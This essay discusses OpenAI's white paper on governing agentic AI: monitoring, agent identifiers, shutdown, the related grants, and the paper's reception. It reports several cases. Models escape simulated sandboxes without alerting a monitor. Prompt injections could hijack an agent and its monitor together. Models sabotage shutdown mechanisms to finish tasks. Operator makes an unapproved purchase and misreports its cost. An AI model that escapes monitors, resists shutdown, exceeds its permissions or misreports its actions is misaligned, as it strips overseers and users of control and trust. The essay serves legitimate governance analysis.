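Few users have time to read everything an agent writes, so the fifth practice is to have a second AI system check whether the agent's reasoning and actions fit the user's goals. The deployer can provide this monitor as a service, or users can set up their own. Shavit called it "the most promising" of the seven practices. When an audience member suggested a checkbox that would send one company's answer to another company's model for review, he said he would love to see more of that.

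Monitoring adds to the cost of running an agent. Using the same model to review everything the agent writes may double that cost, and it rises further if the monitor writes out its reasoning each time. A smaller model would be cheaper but might miss what a more capable agent does. Shavit and colleagues see some hope, since recognising bad behaviour may be easier than producing good behaviour. They also fear that deployers will reduce monitoring to undercut each other on price.

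An imperfect monitor can still improve on a tired user. Anthropic's automatic check missed far fewer dangerous commands than the company's human testers did. But a monitor's success also depends on the information it has. AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. The models included a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards. In the weakest sandbox, it escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign of the trend reversing.

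An attacker may also be able to fool the agent and its monitor together. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in what an agent reads to take over its behaviour. For example, a web page might contain an instruction to send money to an address. If the monitor reads the same page, the instruction may take over the monitor too, so that it doesn't report the attack. A deployer could keep the page out of the monitor's input, but the monitor would then have less information about why the agent made the payment. Using another company's model as the monitor may help, unless it shares the same weakness. The white paper's practices don't cover how to prevent agents from being hijacked, which OpenAI expected to require new practices.

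Monitoring also carries risks for users. A deployer may have to store sensitive records of what users ask their agents to do, and users who know this may censor themselves. Shavit and colleagues worry that governments, especially authoritarian ones, could use monitoring as a means of central control. A monitor that users run themselves would reduce this danger, but a user who intends harm can switch it off.

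*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the layered system OpenAI now uses to monitor its own agents. The lowest layer consists of activation probes, which are detectors that read a model's internal state instead of its text. The white paper mentioned probes as a possible alternative to reading chains of thought, but said the methods were still nascent. The layers above the probes are a reviewer model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, after which people respond. The company says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Outside testers found several ways for an agent to evade an earlier version of the system.

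Most deployers could not copy this arrangement, because OpenAI can read its models' full reasoning and internal states, while companies that build on them get only summaries. OpenAI also uses monitoring alongside alignment, sandboxing and safeguards that block harmful use, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

Poor monitoring also makes it harder to assign blame, which the white paper's scheme requires. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that AI undermines accountability when people cannot monitor it. A ledger can show that an agent bought a plane ticket, but without informative reasoning from the agent, it may be much harder to tell whether the model misread the request, the deployer's instructions misled it, or a web page hijacked it.

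### Tracing an agent to a person

Sometimes neither the user nor the deployer will prevent a harm, for example when a criminal uses an agent to run a scam. The sixth practice, attributability, is meant to deter such people by making it likely that the agent will be traced back to them. Shavit and colleagues suggest giving each running agent a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, that records its user and other information about who is accountable. The identifier could also list the underlying model and any certifications it has received.

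"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" proposes keeping identification optional in many circumstances, because a general requirement could lead to harmful surveillance of how people use AI. But a bank or an online shop could refuse to deal with an unidentified agent when money or private data is at stake. The paper explains that an agent might prove its identity by using a private key, which is a secret number, to sign a message that the other party could check. The internet's certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, could be a starting point.

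Criminals would have a strong incentive to fake identifiers. Shavit compared the problem to banks' "know your customer" checks, which are hard to implement and produce many false positives. A valid signature proves only that the signer had the key, so if someone steals the key, the identifier points to the wrong person. Identifiers also don't help victims who never deal with the agent directly, such as a company whose attacker used an agent to develop an exploit.

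In January 2024, Alan Chan and eleven co-authors developed these ideas in *Visibility into AI Agents*, which examines three measures: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier could come with a card describing the agent and the parties behind it. Real-time monitoring could flag or stop problematic behaviour at once, while logs would help people investigate incidents later. If users run agents themselves, with no deployer to apply these measures, the companies that supply computing power or online tools could require these measures as a condition of access. Chan and his co-authors warn that this could threaten privacy and concentrate power in those companies.

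The identity schemes available in 2026 come largely from web security and payments. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests to websites, so a site can verify that they come from OpenAI's service. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses similar signatures to help merchants tell approved shopping agents from other bots. Google's Agent Payments Protocol has users sign a "mandate" that sets out what an agent may buy.

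A signature on a web request mainly identifies the company that runs the agent, whereas the white paper's goal was to identify the user as well. A mandate comes closer to that goal, and it could have helped prevent the plane ticket purchase, since permission to buy baking supplies doesn't cover a flight. But these schemes work only where websites and merchants check for them. They would not have helped the stranger who lost a gym place unless the booking system had checked the agent's identity.

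### Shutting an agent down

The seventh practice is interruptibility, the ability to turn an agent off. Shavit and colleagues call it crude but critical, because it can still work when other precautions have failed. They suggest requiring deployers to let users shut an agent down at any time, or halt one kind of action, for example by revoking its access to financial credentials. The shutdown should be graceful, meaning it also deals with tasks the agent leaves half done.

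In the white paper's example, a user turns off an agent that is arranging a meeting for five people and has already sent two invitations. If the agent just stops, two people will expect a meeting that nobody is organising. To prevent this, the agent could prepare a script in advance that tells them it has shut down and the meeting may not happen. The script has to run separately, or it will stop along with the agent, and the agent has to update it with every new invitation. The same preparation helps if the agent crashes or loses its internet connection.

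This becomes much harder as tasks get more complicated. If the agent has also booked a room and moved other appointments, someone has to decide which of those changes to undo. Shavit and colleagues think a second agent might have to clean up, and suggest it could search the first agent's transcript for actions whose consequences it needs to deal with. This is another reason to keep good logs.

At the April 2024 talk, someone asked Shavit whether every action an agent takes needs a reverse action. He admitted that his approach was "very cartoon", partly because he didn't have to implement it. He said people must either keep an agent from taking actions that nobody could reverse or accept that they can't shut it off. Accepting that might be justified for a life-saving service, he said, but it would require much higher reliability than agents had. He recommended asking, for each permitted action,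 what would happen if the agent never did anything again.

A literal ban on irreversible actions would rule out the meeting agent, since nobody can unsend an invitation that a guest has read. Shavit's question about the consequences is more useful than the ban. An apology can make up for a cancelled meeting, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's only copy of its data could leave the company without a usable copy. Deployers could base the rule on the damage that would remain after the best available clean-up.

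Agents can also start other agents, and the white paper says the original user should be able to stop all of them gracefully. Shavit noted that some writers on AI risk consider shutdown hopeless because nobody knows how many copies an agent has made. He considered this an engineering problem and found it "weird that nobody's doing it". Shutdown is harder when an agent has messaged agents that belong to someone else, because the user can stop the sender but can't recall the messages or control what the other agents do with them.

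An agent should never obstruct its own shutdown. It might do so because it is malfunctioning or because staying on would help it achieve its goal. Shavit and colleagues suggest making graceful shutdown a primary goal that outranks any other, though they recognise this may be infeasible when an agent is assisting in a life-threatening emergency. In tests since 2025, several language models have sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, even when told to allow the shutdown, while others have complied. The risk of sabotage is also a reason to leave the clean-up to a separate program, since users may struggle to tell an agent that is tidying up from one that is obstructing its shutdown.

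Users may be unable or unwilling to stop an agent that is harming others. The white paper therefore argues that the system deployer and the compute provider should also be able to stop it. They might share responsibility for significant ongoing harm that they could have halted but didn't. Shutdowns might happen automatically in response to warning signs such as a sudden influx of jobs from unknown accounts, much as stock exchanges halt trading after a sharp fall in prices.

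To shut down harmful agents, a compute provider would need to know roughly what its customers' agents are doing, which threatens the customers' privacy. It might also shut down harmless agents by mistake or under pressure. Shavit and colleagues leave open what restrictions should apply. This backstop is weaker for an agent that someone runs at home, where there may be no separate deployer or data centre. If the agent uses a model over the internet, the company hosting the model could still cut off access, but if the model runs on the user's own computer, nobody else may be able to stop the agent.

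In the worst case, nobody can turn an agent off, either because it has copied itself somewhere out of reach or because society depends on it as it does on the electric grid. Shavit and colleagues propose deciding in advance how far developers, deployers and users remain accountable for harm after they lose control, to give them a reason to invest in better controls. That incentive works best for harms a company could afford to pay for. If the damage would far exceed what it could pay, a larger potential bill gives it little more reason to be careful.

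## The research grants and the paper's reception

For each of the seven practices, Shavit and colleagues listed questions they couldn't answer, such as how to test an agent for rare failures. In December 2023, OpenAI offered outside researchers money to work on these questions.

### The grant programme

OpenAI's call for applications, *Research into Agentic AI Systems* (2023), offered $10,000 to $100,000 for projects lasting three to eight months. Some researchers could also receive free use of OpenAI's models. Applications opened on 14 December 2023 and closed on 20 January 2024, and OpenAI planned to notify the winners on 9 February. Anyone could apply, though OpenAI particularly welcomed academics, non-profit organisations and independent researchers. It would not fund commercial products.

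OpenAI sought research on the seven practices and on the indirect effects of agents, such as job losses, adoption races and correlated failures. Some of its questions addressed weaknesses in the practices. On legibility, for example, it asked how to ensure that the reasoning an agent displays is the reasoning it used. OpenAI preferred research that could influence the development of agents within about a year. That probably favoured work on approval prompts or shutdown over work on employment, where the effects would take longer to appear.

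In his April 2024 talk, Shavit said that OpenAI had already allocated "a whole bunch of large grants" and was waiting for the results. He credited "my colleague Rosie", evidently Rosie Campbell, one of the paper's authors, with leading the programme. OpenAI's page for the programme doesn't name any recipients, and there seems to be no public list of them or their papers. Some recipients may have thanked OpenAI in a paper's acknowledgements, which would be easy to miss. Without a list, outsiders can't tell how many projects OpenAI funded or whether any of them answered the white paper's questions.

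Some press reports confused these grants with a larger programme that OpenAI announced on the same day. The Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million fund launched with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, supported technical research on controlling AI systems much smarter than humans. A University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) notice, *OpenAI research grants* (2023), distinguished between the two. It listed Superalignment grants of $100,000 to $2 million, whereas the largest grant for research on agents was $100,000.

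*OpenAI is paying researchers to stop superintelligent AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, presented the agentic grants as part of the Superalignment programme and treated "agentic" as OpenAI's word for superintelligent. *OpenAI Says It Will Pay Researchers To Make Superintelligent AI Systems Safe*, in International Business Times UK, listed the amounts for the agentic grants but gave the Superalignment deadline of 18 February, which was four weeks after the agentic deadline.

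The confusion also obscured the white paper's subject, AI systems that can make mistakes such as buying the wrong plane ticket without being smarter than people. OpenAI's call for applications mentioned GPTs and the Assistants API, which were already on the market.

### Early reactions

Other early readers understood the paper better. Helen Byrne, a vice president at the British chip company Graphcore, interviewed Campbell for a podcast (Byrne, in *Inside OpenAI's trust and safety operation*). She said the paper's points seemed obvious once she read them, though she hadn't thought of them before. She had assumed that a system either was an agent or wasn't, and hadn't considered that there could be degrees. Shavit would probably have been pleased by this, since he told the Forum that best practices "should not surprise anybody".

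Campbell used airlines to explain why competitors might agree on common precautions. Each airline could save money by cutting corners on safety, but a crash scares passengers away from all airlines, so the whole industry benefits from strict standards. The comparison is helpful but probably too optimistic, because plane crashes are widely reported, while often only the user knows that an agent has failed, and the company that sold it may be able to settle the matter with a refund.

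The audience at Shavit's talk was friendly, as one would expect at OpenAI's own forum, but several people asked about things the paper had left out. A family physician asked how companies would involve the people who use these systems. Shavit said he wasn't working on that, and suggested doctors and nurses could decide through their existing professional bodies what they expect from an agent. Another participant asked about agents that belong to different organisations and give each other instructions. Shavit replied that the paper hadn't explored such settings in much depth.

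Artem Trotsiuk, who worked on risk frameworks at Stanford, said the hardest part of his work had been getting anyone to enforce them. Shavit thought customers could do some of the enforcing. People get annoyed when an agent does its tasks badly, so something "like a Yelp for agents" could reward companies that take precautions. Reviews might help with unwanted plane tickets, but they would do little for the stranger who lost a gym place, because the agent's user was better off and had no reason to leave a bad one.

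### Influence on research and official guidance

Chan and colleagues used the word "agentic" before the white paper did, and research on artificial agents is decades older. Several later works, including Bent's, have borrowed the white paper's definition or its components. Research that takes one of the paper's seven practices and tests it is harder to find, although many people have studied the same problems.

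Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, cite the white paper in describing agentic AI and what developers and deployers should do. They cite it, among others, when they say deployers should ensure constant oversight. But the white paper reserves human approval for the most consequential actions and leaves much of the rest to automatic monitoring.

The white paper isn't among the works Raji and Bashir reviewed. They searched five databases for research from 2020 to 2025, found more than 3,000 papers and narrowed them to 54 on the governance of agentic AI. They dropped 33 that lacked peer review. The remaining 21 include both papers by Chan and his co-authors and O'Keefe's *Law-Following AI*. Raji and Bashir label only one of the 21 as empirical, a study of what practitioners think about governing agents in business processes. Most of the others are conceptual or legal.

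They conclude that the field is at an early stage. Their method somewhat overstates this, because it left out work without peer review and ended before the 2026 experiments on approval prompts. The review does show that academic lawyers disagree about who should pay when an agent causes harm, a question the white paper left open. In one of the reviewed papers, published in 2020, Lior argues for strict liability, with much of the burden on the product's manufacturer, and rejects legal personality for agents. In another, Hughes and colleagues favor a limited legal personality, so that agents could enter into contracts and bear responsibility themselves.

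Raji and Bashir also discuss Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, launched at Davos on 22 January 2026. They call it the first governance framework specifically for agentic AI, and knew of no other when they wrote. It advises organisations to assess and limit risks in advance, make humans meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place and enable users to act responsibly. The white paper gives much the same advice, but this is poor evidence of influence, since anyone writing rules for software that acts by itself would probably recommend testing it, limiting its powers and keeping a person responsible.

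### What companies document about their agents

In April 2025, sixteen months after the white paper, Ruchika Joshi of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained that companies were deploying agents faster than they could answer basic questions about them. Joshi (2025) listed six such questions in *Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers*. She doesn't mention the white paper, but several of her questions overlap with those it raises: when an agent should ask for approval, whether others can identify it, and who is responsible for the harm it causes. Others concern matters that the seven practices largely leave out, such as how companies protect agents from hijacking and whether users become emotionally attached to them.

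One of her examples resembles the white paper's story of the plane ticket. A user asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, to find the cheapest eggs at a nearby shop. It bought a dozen for $31 without asking and misreported the cost. OpenAI had said that Operator would require the user's confirmation. A year earlier, Shavit had told the Forum that, as far as he knew, no OpenAI system could make a purchase without a review.

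By the white paper's test, OpenAI would be accountable for the eggs. It had trained the model and deployed the agent, so it couldn't blame another company, and the approval step had failed. But Joshi notes that most developers supply their agents "as-is", under terms that disclaim responsibility. She also objects to companies calling agents "research previews" while including them in paid products. The EU had meanwhile dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have let consumers sue over harm caused by a developer's or user's fault.

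*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader picture of what companies disclose. It covers 30 general-purpose agents, chosen from 95 candidates, that were publicly available and either popular or made by a major company. For each agent, the team looked for 45 pieces of information in public sources as of 31 December 2025. A second researcher checked every entry, and the companies had four weeks to correct mistakes. They gave substantive comments on only four of the agents.

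Eight of the Index's 45 items concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, making 240 entries across the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of these entries (56%). Many of their findings bear on the white paper's practices, although they didn't design the Index around the paper and don't cite it.

| Practice | What companies had documented for the 30 agents |
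|---|---|
| Testing | Four agents had a safety report of their own, separate from the one for the underlying model. For 25, the company disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 there was no information about outside testing. |
| Limits and approval | Nine ran in a sandbox or similar isolated environment. Three that work through a command line asked before sensitive operations such as editing files, and four browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as payments. |
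| Legibility | Ten showed detailed records of their actions along with their reasoning. Six showed only a summary of the reasoning. |
| Attributability | For 21, there was no documented policy of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Seven had stable identifiers that websites could check, while six made their traffic look like that of an ordinary Chrome browser. |
| Interruptibility | Twenty had a way to pause or stop them. Four had no documented way, even though they could run by themselves. |

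These figures measure documentation, and a company may take precautions it doesn't publish. Staufer and colleagues didn't test any of the agents. They also left out agents built for a single field, such as law, and products have changed since the end of 2025. Even so, the lack of documentation is a problem for the white paper's scheme. A customer can't choose the more careful of two deployers if neither describes its precautions, and a victim may need a lawsuit to find out which ones a company took.

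It also counts against Shavit's hope that reputation would strongly influence how companies behave. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, is one of the three products that Staufer and colleagues examined more closely, partly because of public interest in it. It was among the most autonomous agents in the Index and lacked the approval steps that ChatGPT's agent uses for sensitive actions. They found no safety evaluation specific to Comet and no outside testing, although security researchers had shown that text on a web page could hijack it. Companies were more willing to advertise what their agents could do, with benchmark results available for nine of the 30. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that governments may need to require disclosure.

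Another of the three products shows how hard it can be to separate the white paper's roles. HubSpot, a business software company, lets its customers build agents from templates that run on OpenAI's models. The customer decides what the agent does and whether its actions need approval. Approval is on by default, but an agent that starts automatically, for instance when a record changes, can run without it. Because HubSpot can't foresee every use and the customer can't inspect the model, each may know only part of what went wrong when an agent fails. Thirteen of the 30 agents in the Index are business platforms of this general kind, so the question of how to divide a shared role, which the white paper left aside, now affects a large part of the market.

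Almost all the agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. This makes the white paper's warning about correlated failures more pressing. Staufer and colleagues also see an advantage, since evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models. But testing the model alone can't show how an agent will behave once a company gives it tools and permissions.

### What became of the authors' team

By the time of his April 2024 talk, Shavit had moved from policy research to a policy planning team in OpenAI's global affairs department. Campbell told Byrne that the policy research team usually developed and piloted ideas, then handed successful ones to other teams to implement. If an idea concerned public policy, the global affairs team could take it to governments. The white paper's influence within OpenAI therefore depended partly on people who hadn't written it.

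Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. He said the company had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). He also thought people would take warnings about AI more seriously from outside the industry, because they often dismiss the industry's own warnings as hype. OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team he had led, which worked on preparing the company and society for artificial general intelligence, and moved its staff to other teams. The company said it was excited to learn from his independent work, and offered him funding and early access to its models. He hadn't decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence.

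Brundage's farewell post is also relevant to the white paper's hopes for agreed precautions. He wrote that companies are encouraged to cut corners because their interests differ from society's and because outsiders struggle to verify how safe their systems are. He thought regulation could help with the first problem. The white paper had left room for regulators to require its practices but hadn't called on them to do so.

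Campbell left soon afterwards. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* reported that she cited Brundage's departure and the end of the AGI Readiness team. In her farewell message to colleagues, she listed governing agentic systems among the subjects she had worked on and said she could no longer see a place for herself to do this kind of work at OpenAI. An eight-month grant project that began in February 2024 would have finished in October, just as the team was breaking up. The timing might help explain why the results are so hard to find, though nobody at OpenAI appears to have said so.

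David Robinson, another of the paper's authors, resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that the company moved from launch to launch too quickly to take proper care. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's term for releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

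In her interview with Byrne, Campbell had defended iterative deployment for problems that a company could fix afterwards, but not for catastrophic or irreversible ones. Robinson's criticism is harder to reconcile with the white paper he helped write. He thought OpenAI's main problem was its culture rather than a missing rule, and a list of agreed precautions can't do much for a company that doesn't give its staff enough time to follow them.
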